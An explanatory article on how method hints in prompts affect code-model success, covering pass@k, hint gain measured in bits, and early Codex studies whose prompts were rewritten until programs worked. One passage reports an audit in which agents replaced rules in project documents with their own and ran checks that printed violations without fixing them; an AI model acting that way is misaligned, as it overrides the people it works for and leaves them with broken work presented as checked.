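# Prompt specificity in code generation: when a model succeeds only if it is told how to solve the task

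## Code models, prompts, and the difference between stating a task and stating its solution

In code generation, prompt specificity is the amount and kind of detail in a request for a program. A request can state only what the program should do, or it can also say how to do it, by naming an algorithm, listing the steps in order or pointing to ready-made code. Language models sometimes fail when the prompt states only the task but write a correct program once it includes the method. Interpreting such a success as evidence about the model takes some care.

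A code model is a language model that people use to write programs from a text description. A language model, as *Omokage* (2026) defines it, predicts a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and draws one. Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce different programs on different runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code model that OpenAI trained on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. General-purpose models have since taken over most of this work, so the term now describes a use more than a separate product. Many of them work as agents, running commands and reading the results over many steps. Unlike a model that gets a single reply, an agent can run its own program, notice that it is too slow and try something else.

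The prompt is the text that the model receives. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Benchmark prompts often have three parts, which *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) calls the preamble, the description and the signature. The preamble holds any helper functions and import lines. Import lines load libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that a program can call. The description states the problem in ordinary words, and the signature is the line of code that gives the function's name and inputs. The model then writes the body of the function.

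### Tests and scores

Researchers judge the finished program by running it on tests that the model was not shown. Each test feeds in an input and compares the output with the right answer. HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

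Hidden tests can require something that the prompt never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a repair task, taken from a real software project, whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description does not contain that name, so a program that fixes the reported problem under any other function name fails. Tests can also be too weak and let incomplete programs pass. HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, adds about 764 tests per problem to catch such programs, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

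Two scores recur throughout this subject. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves with at least one of k attempts. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n of programs for each task, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the tasks:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 3 programs out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The choice of k matters here because a model that finds the right method in one attempt out of fifty scores very low on pass@1 but high on pass@100.

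Both scores lose their meaning if the test task or its solution was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions of an upcoming exam, since even those who do not memorise the answers will do better than students who never saw them. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public collections for the contest site Codeforces.

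### One task, five prompts

One small task is to count how many pairs of numbers in a list of a million add up to a given target. The obvious program checks every pair.

```python
def count_pairs(numbers, target):
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target:
                count += 1
    return count
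```

This program is correct, and it is fast on a list of ten numbers. But a million numbers form about 500 billion pairs. The USACO Guide, a training site for the American computing olympiad, conservatively estimates that a contest server performs 100 million operations per second. At that speed the program would run for well over an hour, while the contest allows a Python program 4 seconds.

For each number x, the only possible partner is target − x, so the faster program looks up how many times that partner has already appeared. A hash table, such as a Python dictionary, makes this lookup almost instantly because it uses each key to compute where the key's value is stored.

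```python
def count_pairs(numbers, target):
    seen = {}
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        count += seen.get(target - x, 0)
        seen[x] = seen.get(x, 0) + 1
    return count
```

This version goes through the list once. A dictionary lookup takes constant time on average, according to the Python documentation's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types*, while the time needed to search a list grows in proportion to its length. The difference in speed between the two programs is typical of contest problems. A slow solution is usually easy to find and, in the words of soi.ch's textbook chapter *Time complexity*, "the real challenge is to invent a fast algorithm".

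A person could ask for this program in at least five ways.

| Version | What the prompt says |
|---|---|
| Goal alone | Write a Python function that counts the pairs in a list of numbers that add up to a target. |
| Full specification | Write `count_pairs(numbers, target)` in Python, returning the number of pairs that add up to the target. The list holds up to 1,000,000 integers, some of them negative or repeated. A pair is any two different positions, so `[5, 5, 5]` with target 10 has three pairs. An empty list gives 0. The function must finish within 4 seconds. |
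| Algorithm named | The full specification, plus: "Use a hash table." |
| Steps spelled out | The full specification, plus: "Go through the list once, keeping a dictionary of how often each number has occurred so far. For each number x, first add the count stored for target − x to the total, then raise the count for x by one." |
| Library named | The full specification, plus: "Use `Counter` from Python's `collections`." |

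The goal alone leaves open what counts as a pair. With the list `[1, 5, 5, 5, 9]` and target 10, the answer is 4 if pairs of positions count and 2 if only distinct pairs of values do. The goal also leaves out the size of the list, so a model that returns the double loop has done what the prompt asked. If the hidden tests include a list of a million numbers, that program fails because the prompt didn't mention size. It would pass if the tests used only short lists. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, make the same point with programs for the Fibonacci numbers, where a very slow method and a very fast one both pass as long as the inputs stay small.

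The full specification settles all of this without mentioning a method, so the model has to find one. Naming the hash table gives it most of the method, but the model must still work out that the table should hold counts, since a table that records only whether a number has occurred would miss repeated pairs. It must also look up the partner before storing x, or a 5 will pair with itself. The version with the steps settles these points too, so the model has little left to do except translate the steps into Python.

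`Counter` falls somewhere in between. The Python documentation's *collections* page describes it as a dictionary for counting objects, so mentioning it in a prompt reveals both the hash table and what to put in it. The model still has to determine how to use the counts. If it tallies the whole list first, it has to avoid counting each pair twice and treat a number equal to half the target separately.

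### Specification and method hint

The specification is the part of a prompt that says what the program must do: its inputs, outputs, limits and special cases. A method hint says how to do it, by naming an algorithm, a sequence of steps, a theorem or a library. A practical test for telling them apart is whether a program could be correct without following the sentence. A program that violates "a pair is any two different positions" will give wrong answers, but one that doesn't follow "use a hash table" can still be correct. For the related task of finding one such pair, the USACO Guide gives a second solution that sorts the list and moves two pointers inward from its ends. The same idea can be used to count pairs, with some care over repeated numbers.

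The specification determines which programs are acceptable, and a method hint points to some of them without changing which ones are. Success rates with and without a hint can therefore be compared using the same hidden tests. The hint gain is the success rate with a method hint minus the success rate without it, for the same model and tasks. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100 from the specification and 70 when each prompt also names the algorithm, the hint gain is 40 percentage points. An improvement from the goal alone to the full specification is not a hint gain, because the added sentences state what counts as correct.

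A hint can also be bad. A dictionary lookup takes time proportional to the number of entries in the worst case, when every key hashes to the same slot. The USACO Guide warns that its hash-table solution exceeds the time limit on a few tests designed to cause such collisions.

The two categories overlap slightly. A size limit belongs to the specification, but an experienced contestant also reads it as a clue to the solution. The USACO Guide has a table of which running times suit which input sizes, and an input of a million entries rules out any method that looks at every pair. In the list of prompt ingredients that Zi and colleagues drew up with a model's help, a target for running time counts as a constraint, while an algorithm, a data structure or a breakdown into steps counts as design guidance. They class required libraries separately, as part of how the code fits into a larger system.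 That seems right for a project that already depends on a library, but the pair-counting task can be solved without `Counter`, so naming it there is purely a hint.

A prompt's length is a poor guide to the kind of detail it contains. One task printed by Zi and colleagues asks for an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a list of frequencies back into the signal they came from. The original prompt states the goal, shows a sample input and output, and declares a forward transform (FFT) that the program may call. A much shorter variant reads, "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." This variant omits the sample input and output but gives almost the entire method in ten words. The program flips the sign of each number's imaginary part, runs the forward transform, flips the signs again and divides by the length of the list. An experiment that orders prompts by word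 count alone would rank the short variant as less informative, but it is more informative for a model whose difficulty lies in finding the method.

### What a name gives away

Even a prompt with no description can contain a hint in the function's signature. In one HumanEval problem, the function is named `incr_list`, from which a programmer can guess that it increments the elements of a list, while the name `solution` in another problem gives no hint. The most minimal prompt that Zi and colleagues use contains only the preamble and signature, but for one task this includes the name `prefixSum`. A prefix sum is a running total, so anyone who knows the term knows both the task and the simple loop that performs it. In the pair-counting task, `count_pairs(numbers, target)` reveals only the goal, but adding an input `seen_counts: dict` would reveal the method. *The Impact of Prompt Programming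 on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) treats the signature as a separate prompting technique, since a model may infer types from the names of the inputs.

Experimenters can control for the hints that function names give a model. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) replaced the HumanEval function names with `foo` and, in a separate run, kept the names but deleted the descriptions. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) names each function after the number of the forum post its task came from, as in `f_3844801`.

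Context can suggest a method without describing it. Narula and colleagues split a prompt into a specification and a cue, meaning incidental words outside the specification, such as a remark that the code is for a prototype or a line that imports a library. A method hint can also work partly as a cue. "Hash table" next to "pairs that add up to a target" is the wording of a very common exercise, and a model may respond with template completion, filling in the familiar solution to that exercise.

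### What has the test measured?

When a model fails on the full specification but succeeds once the prompt spells out the steps, a natural interpretation divides programming into method finding, which is working out a correct and fast enough way to solve the task, and implementation, which is turning a chosen method into a working program. On this view, the version with the steps measures implementation, the full specification measures both, and the model lacks the ability to find methods. This division fits the advice in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, to measure the components of an ability separately. The review is about construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim that people base on it.

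Other explanations fit the same pair of results. The steps may have clarified part of the specification that the model had misread, such as whether a number can pair with itself. They may have cued a stock program that the model could already produce, so that naming the method mainly made that program more likely. With one attempt per prompt, the difference may also be luck.

Success on the full specification needs the same scrutiny. Bean and colleagues suggest saying what a contested ability excludes, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". The USACO Guide publishes Python solutions to a problem closely related to the pair-counting task. A model that solves the task without a hint may be recalling a page like that one, in which case neither prompt is a test of whether the model can find a method.

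## Why naming the method can turn failure into success

A code model can fail a task even though it is able to write every line of the solution. It first has to settle on a method, and if the method is a bad one, careful implementation won't save the program. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, express this as a sum over "sketches", meaning plain-language descriptions of how a program could work. With methods in place of sketches, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

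$$P(\text{solve}\mid\text{task})=\sum_{m}P(m\mid\text{task})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{task},m)$$

The sum runs over every method m the model might choose. Each term is the chance that the model picks m times the chance that it then implements m correctly. The pair-counting task has terms for the double loop, the hash table, sorting the list, and ideas that don't work at all. If the tests include long lists, the double loop's term is zero however well the model implements it.

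A hint that names a method replaces the model's own choice of method. If the model follows the hint, its chance of success is the chance that it implements the named method correctly, however rarely it would have chosen that method by itself.

### Rare methods and absent ones

Suppose only one method works, and the model picks it 5% of the time and implements it correctly 80% of the time. Pass@1 is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Naming the method in the prompt raises this to 80%, a hint gain of 76 percentage points. Even without the hint, if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. But someone who tries each prompt once will most likely see a failure without the hint and a success with it, and may wrongly conclude that the model cannot find the method.

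A model that never picks the method but implements it equally well would still have a hinted rate of 80%. Its hint gain would be 80 points, almost the same as the previous model's, but its pass@100 would be zero. Hint gain alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish a model that rarely picks the method from one that never does.

A few extra attempts don't settle the matter either. A model with a 4% success rate has about a two in three chance of failing ten times in a row, and it needs 74 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Even a hundred straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

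Repeated attempts at one task with the same prompt are independent as long as the settings leave some randomness in the output. However, pass@100 can't be calculated from an average over many tasks alone. A model that scores 4% on a benchmark might have a 4% chance of solving each task, in which case pass@100 is about 98%. It might instead always solve 4 tasks out of 100 and never solve the rest, in which case pass@100 is also 4%. Distinguishing these cases requires the success rate for each task.

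Whether a model "never" solves a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, note that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) adds that even randomly drawn tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. A usable definition of "never" therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, call a problem hard for a model if pass@k stays close to zero at a large k, and test values of k up to 128.

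Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so it can make a rare method common, but it has nothing to strengthen if no attempt succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this distinction to interpret scores before and after training. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k does not change, training has mainly made existing solutions more likely. If the model instead solves problems that it could not solve before with the same number of attempts, training has extended what it can do.

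Hints can help start this process. Qu and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems and included the short opening of a human solution in some of the prompts. The model could build on an opening even when it could not have produced it, and after training, some of the improvement carried over to the same problems without the opening. So a model may later learn to use a method that it cannot come up with today.

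### The size of a hint in bits

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much a hint contributed. A rise from 40% to 80% and a rise from 0.04% to 40% are both gains of about 40 points, but the first one doubles the success rate and the second multiplies it by a thousand. The ratio of the two rates captures this, and its logarithm to base 2 gives the size of the hint in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{\text{success rate with the hint}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

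With success rates of 80% and 4%, the ratio is 20 and the hint's size is about 4.3 bits. The implementation rate cancels out of the ratio, so this is also the information needed to single out an option with a 5% chance, such as one of twenty equally likely methods. The model needs 25 attempts on average for one success without the hint and 1.25 with it. Each additional bit doubles the factor by which the hint reduces attempts. A 10-bit hint cuts them by a factor of about a thousand and a 30-bit hint by about a billion, at which point the method might as well be absent from the model. If the model never picks the method, the hint's size is infinite.

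Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same ratio as part of a measure that they call hint reliance. They take each correct solution that the model wrote with the hint, compare its probability with and without the hint, and average the logarithms. They prove that the result has two parts:

$$\text{hint reliance}=\log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}}{p}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

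Here p is the success rate without the hint. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. Suppose the hash table and the sorting method both work, and the model picks each 5% of the time and implements either one correctly 80% of the time. The success rate without the hint is then 8%, and naming the hash table raises it to 80%, a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. The hint also rules out half of the correct solutions, so the divergence adds 1 bit, which makes the prompt more specific but doesn't make success more likely.

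Hints also differ in how much of the solution they give. Xia and colleagues contrast a suggestion to try factoring an expression with a hint that gives the factors. Similarly, the spelled-out steps for pair counting give more of the solution than the name "hash table" does. If the steps raised the implementation rate from 80% to 100%, they would be worth 4.6 bits instead of 4.3.

A hint of a few words can be enough because the model may have only a few candidate methods to choose from. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this argument about training examples in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. If a model has m equally likely rules for a task and one example fits only one of them, that example removes log m bits of uncertainty. They also note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in the model's behaviour before any training, which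 is also the problem with a low pass@1.

### Many attempts need a checker

A pass@100 of 98% means there is a 98% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts is correct. On average only four of them are, so a user who picks one at random has a 4% chance of getting a correct program. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if most attempts share the same mistake.

Brown and colleagues measured this gap on school and competition mathematics, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), but accuracy with the best of these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

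Code has the advantage that tests can check it, but only if the tests are good. If weak tests let through 5% of the wrong programs in the example, about five wrong programs pass alongside the four correct ones, and more attempts don't improve that proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this problem by using HumanEval's original tests as the checker and the larger HumanEval+ test set as the standard of correctness. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any imperfect checker.

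A method hint, by contrast, improves a single attempt and doesn't require a checker, so it is useful in practice even when the model would eventually have found the method on its own.

### How well the formula fits real models

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of idea decides the outcome. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write five solution sketches for each of 75 contest problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Success rates clustered towards 0% and 100% much more strongly for individual sketches than for whole problems. They concluded that most of the variation comes from whether the sketch is right. Supplying a correct sketch, even one of about ten tokens, also raised the model's success rate.

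Some of this clustering is automatic, since dividing attempts into groups can spread the success rates out but can't pull them together. A sketch can also contain a misreading of the task, so good and bad sketches may differ in more than the method. Still, if implementation had been the main difficulty, few sketches would have had success rates close to 100%.

Other evidence suggests that implementation can be the bottleneck. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports experiments on mathematics problems in which one model splits the problem into steps and another carries them out. Using a larger model to carry out the steps raised accuracy more than using a larger model to split the problem. Splitting a problem isn't quite the same as finding a method, but the result is a reason not to assume that finding the method is always the bottleneck.

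The implementation rate also depends on how the hint presents the method. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, extracted strategies from human and model solutions to competition problems and gave them, one at a time, to two small reasoning models. A strategy's frequency in successful solutions poorly predicted whether it helped as a hint. The source also mattered. For example, setting up coordinates tended to work better as a hint when it came from a model's solution, while similar-triangle arguments tended to work better when they came from a human's. Human strategies are often terse and leave out steps. A low success rate with a hint can therefore mean that the hint omits too much, and the formula's single remaining term is the chance that the model acts correctly on that particular wording.

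### Three explanations of a hint gain

Success rates of 4% without the spelled-out steps and 80% with them can also arise when the model has no difficulty finding a method. Suppose it interprets the task as the tests require only one time in twenty, but then always picks a workable method. The spelled-out steps would settle both the interpretation and the method, and the success rate would again rise to 80%. In that case, a sentence clarifying the task would have worked just as well. Template completion is a third possible explanation.

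| Explanation | Typical failures without the hint | What should help about as much | What should reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification was incomplete | Programs that work for a different reading of the task | The missing requirement, stated without a method | Completing the specification in both prompts |
| The model could not find the method | Programs that are too slow or rest on a wrong idea | The same idea in unfamiliar words, or another method that works | More attempts, if the method is rare but not absent |
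| The hint called up a stored pattern | Failures of any kind | The pattern's usual name, with little else | Changing the task so that the familiar program no longer fits |

Agents given incomplete specifications can fail even when the missing information is available to them. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failures by agents that had received only partial instructions. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about the true requirements. In 25 cases it replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own, and in 21 it ran a check that printed the violation but never fixed it. Because the audit covered only failures under partial instructions, it doesn't show how often agents fail with complete ones. It does suggest that stating the requirement plainly could fix many programs, even if the prompt doesn't name a method.

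It is harder to tell whether a method's name helps the model find the method or recall a stored pattern, since it can do both. One test is to compare prompts that name the method with prompts that describe its steps without naming it. The description contains more of the method, so if the model succeeds only with the name, it is probably relying on a stored pattern associated with that name. Another test is to alter or disguise the task so that the stock program would give wrong answers, but someone who understood the method could adapt it.

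Both explanations can hold for the same task. A model may fail to find the hash-table method until the prompt names it, then reproduce a program it has seen many times. The improvement from the hint would be evidence that the model has trouble finding the method, but its success with the hint would be weak evidence that it can implement an unfamiliar one.

### Views on what a prompt does

Several researchers have described prompting in general as selecting something the model already has. People often prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with a few solved examples, and the usual interpretation was that it learned the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that the examples mostly locate a task the model learned in training. In their French-to-English test, a bare format that named the two languages and gave no examples scored 33.3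 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while their reproduction of OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. This was a single task, though, and OpenAI's own figure with 64 examples was higher, at 38.3.

"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" uses the word "signifier" for a phrase that calls up a learned behaviour without explaining how to carry it out. "Use a hash table" is a signifier in this sense, but spelled-out steps are not. On this view, a signifier can help only if the model has already learned what it refers to. The paper also describes prompts as constraints, which should be inconsistent with unwanted outputs, and naming the hash table rules out a double loop. It recommends reporting separately the cases in which a model never attempted the task. For code, this would separate many failures of specification from failures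 of method.

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an October 2023 essay on his site *Sparks in the Wind*, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database that holds millions of programs as well as facts. The programs are transformations that the model can apply to text, not Python code. Part of a prompt acts as a key that retrieves a program, and the rest is the program's input. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key, and Shakespeare and the poem are the inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a slightly different program, and finding a good prompt requires a search. Chollet presents this as one mental model among several.

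Chollet also argues that no such search would be necessary if models understood what people told them, since replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" adds no information about the task. This is a fair point about synonyms, but it doesn't apply to method hints, which do add information. Even a student who understands a question can benefit from being told how to solve it. A gain from a hint supports Chollet's view only to the extent that the gain depends on the hint's exact wording.

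The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) is more sceptical. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct likely text piece by piece from what they absorbed in training, which can look like reasoning. His evidence came from testing models up to GPT-4 on planning puzzles, and included a sharp drop in GPT-4's performance when his group disguised the names. Those models are several generations old, so new tests are needed to establish whether his conclusions apply to current ones.

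Kambhampati's warning about hints applies to old and new models alike. He compares coaxing a model towards an answer with questioning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around it. If a person who knows the solution keeps prompting until the model reaches it, the person deserves the credit. He therefore asks whether a prompt adds knowledge about the problem or merely urges the model to try again, and who certifies the final answer. By that standard, whoever wrote "use a hash table" found the method. He recommends pairing the model's guesses with an external checker, which also makes a large number of attempts useful.

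### Procedures in the training data

Descriptions of prompting as retrieval leave open whether the model retrieves a finished program or a general procedure that it then applies to a new case. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for an answer in the training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the text both had trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations.

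For every question, Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Measuring this directly would mean removing a document and retraining the model, which would take far too much computation to do millions of times. They instead used influence functions, which approximate the effect from the model's gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes the model.

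If the models had been looking up answers to the reasoning questions, documents containing those answers should have ranked among the most influential. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this difference, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained answers to individual steps but ranked below the top 500.

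The influential documents tended to demonstrate the procedure instead. For the slope questions, documents showing how to compute a slope in code or formulas appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. The factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Code was strongly over-represented among the influential documents.

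These results make it hard to separate recall sharply from reasoning. A model that applies a remembered slope formula to new numbers is doing some of both, and so is a programmer who adapts a familiar counting loop. Later work suggests that learning procedures also helps models learn other material. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that training models first on abstract, rule-generated data improves what they then learn from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

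Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed highly influential documents, although they think this is unlikely to explain the pattern. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they don't deny that models sometimes repeat memorised answers. The study is also limited as evidence about method hints because its questions largely reveal the procedure. For example, a question that asks for the slope of a line already names what to compute. The study is therefore better evidence about how models carry out a known procedure than about how they find one when the task doesn't indicate it.

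## Early case reports: Codex and Copilot with the method written into the prompt

In 2021 and 2022, several research groups reported that Codex often failed on university and beginner exercises as written but solved them once someone had reworked the prompt. Codex is several generations behind the models of 2026, so its success rates are weak evidence of what a current model needs to be told. But it is still common to follow the researchers' procedure of rewording a prompt until the program runs and then crediting the new wording.

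### Rewriting a question until the program works

Drori and Verma (2021), in *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis*, took 30 questions from the textbook for an MIT linear algebra course and 30 from homework for a similar course at Columbia University. They gave each question to Codex and ran the program it wrote. If the result was wrong, they edited the question and tried again. They report "perfect accuracy", but this mainly shows that they kept editing each question until the result was right.

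Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, rewrote 40 probability questions in a similar way and also reported a correct program for every one. Some of their prompts only turn the question into a request for a program. Others hint at the method by asking for a simulation, in which the program plays out a random situation many times and counts the results. Prompts that they call "concept-grounded" add a relevant definition, equation or theorem, and naming a theorem is also a method hint.

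Codex solved some of the questions as written, such as one asking for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix. For other questions, the rewritten prompt contains much of the solution.

| Report | What the original question asks for | What the rewritten prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Drori and Verma | The dimension of a matrix's null space (the vectors that the matrix turns into zero) | The library function that computes a null space, and where to read its dimension |
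| Drori and Verma | The coordinates of the vector (2, 1) in a given basis | The two equations to solve: 2x + y = 2 and −0.5x + y = 1 |
| Drori and Verma | The determinants of 2A, −A, A² and A⁻¹, for a 4 × 4 matrix A with determinant ½ | A rule for each one, such as "16 times the determinant of A" |
| Tang and colleagues | The chance that a coin that landed heads twice is the fair one of two coins | The words "using Bayes' Theorem" |
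| Tang and colleagues | The chance that a random raisin lies in the bottom third of a cereal box | The integrals to compute and an instruction to divide them |

In the coin question, a person has one fair coin and one that lands heads three times out of four, picks one at random and flips two heads in a row. The rewritten version keeps these facts, states outright that the choice between the coins is 50-50, and asks for a program that uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Codex still had to fit the numbers into the theorem. Its program evaluates one expression:

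$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12}{\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac34\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac12}=\frac{4}{13}$$

The raisin prompt left Codex much less to do. The original question describes a box 30 cm tall in which the raisins are denser near the bottom, with 40 − h raisins per centimetre at height h. The rewritten prompt leaves out the raisins, the box and the probability. It gives the range of h, followed by the instruction "Integrate f(h) = 40 - h from 0 to 10" and another to divide by the integral from 0 to 30. The result is 350/750, or 7/15. Whoever wrote the prompt had already done the only difficult step, which was working out that the probability is a ratio of two integrals.

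The determinant prompt goes further by including the rule that the determinant of A² is half that of A. This is true only because A's determinant is ½, so whoever wrote the prompt had already solved that part of the question.

### Text similarity as a measure of help

Both groups tried to measure how much the rewriting had contributed, by comparing each original question with the prompt that finally worked. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. If q is the vector for the original question and r is the vector for the rewritten one, their cosine similarity is

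$$\frac{q\cdot r}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Drori and Verma found a median similarity of 90% for the Columbia questions and 80% for the MIT ones. Tang and colleagues found averages of 0.80 and 0.79 for their two sets. Both groups concluded that the questions needed only minor changes.

The changes may be small edits to the text and still give the model a lot of help. A cruder version of the measure would record only which words a text contains. If a question has 60 different words and the rewritten prompt adds three new ones, the similarity is 60/√(60 × 63), or about 0.98, whether the three words are "using Bayes' theorem" or "in tidy Python". An embedding also responds to meaning, so it would probably score these two additions slightly differently. But it still measures how much the text has changed, and naming a theorem can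 give the model most of a method while leaving the topic and nearly all of the wording unchanged.

The measure can also err in the other direction. Deleting a long, irrelevant story from a question may greatly lower the similarity without supplying any method. The comparison also uses only the original and final versions, leaving out the failed drafts in between, so a question that took one edit can have the same score as one that took fifteen.

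The hint gain or the hint's size in bits would be a better measure, but both require repeated attempts at each question with and without the added words, and neither group reports such attempts.

### Stock phrases and solved examples

In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to replace most of the rewriting with an automatic procedure. They drew 265 questions at random, 25 from each of seven university courses and 15 from each of six topics in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They left out questions that contained images or required proofs.

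Codex first received each question either as written or with stock phrases such as "write a program", "using SymPy" or "using simulation". SymPy is a Python library that does algebra and calculus with symbols instead of numbers. This stage solved 71% of the course questions. For each remaining question, the system added the most similar solved question from the same course, along with its program, to the prompt. If that didn't work, it added the next most similar one, up to about five. This raised the total to 81%. People then wrote prompts for the rest.

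The handwritten prompts can amount to worked solutions. In one question, a force of 10 pounds holds a spring stretched by 4 inches, and the task is to find the work needed to stretch it to 6 inches. The prompt includes the conversion from inches to feet, Hooke's law, the calculation of the spring constant and the limits of the integral. Drori and colleagues label this prompt as manual, so it doesn't count towards the 81%.

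The line between automatic and manual isn't always clear, however. One prompt labeled "Automatic Zero-Shot" includes an instruction for Codex to sum an infinite series "by running a large number of iterations". This method isn't in the original question, and the wording doesn't resemble the stock phrases that Drori and colleagues describe. They don't explain what rule produced it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, called the system impressive but objected to several of the claims. One objection is that SymPy does the mathematics and Codex only translates the English question into the right call. People built the SymPy library by hand, drawing on about sixty years of work on symbolic algebra. Davis writes that SymPy does the mathematics "in all cases", which is too strong. The program for a radioactive decay question,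 for example, just multiplies the starting amount by a power of one half. But Davis is right about many of the calculus questions. To integrate ln(1 + x²), Codex only had to call a function named `integrate`, while a student must find a technique such as integration by parts.

Success with "using SymPy" in the prompt is not evidence that Codex could have found the mathematical method, because the library already contains it. Calling a suitable library is still good programming, and choosing the function is a small part of finding a method. Drori and colleagues say they got the best results when the prompt named a library, but they don't report how much difference it made. Later studies have measured this effect directly.

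In one case, the original question asks for a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", which means working through a limit. Codex's program instead called SymPy's built-in differentiation function, and Drori and colleagues counted the question as solved. Davis points out that the exercise was presumably meant to make the student carry out the derivation. A named method is usually a hint, but here it is part of the specification, because an answer that skips it doesn't do what the question asks.

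### The answer key

Davis's most serious objection concerns the solved examples. The system added them only to questions it hadn't yet solved, so it needed a way to detect that the previous attempt had failed. Davis suspected that it was comparing the output with the recorded answer. If so, Davis wrote, the results with solved examples "must be thrown out" or at least come with a large asterisk. Davis called such a comparison cheating in the technical sense and did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

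Drori and colleagues' description of their method confirms the suspicion, since they write that they add another solved example if the generated code "does not output the correct answer". Davis describes the procedure the same way in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023) and calls the 81% figure "highly misleading". Drori and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

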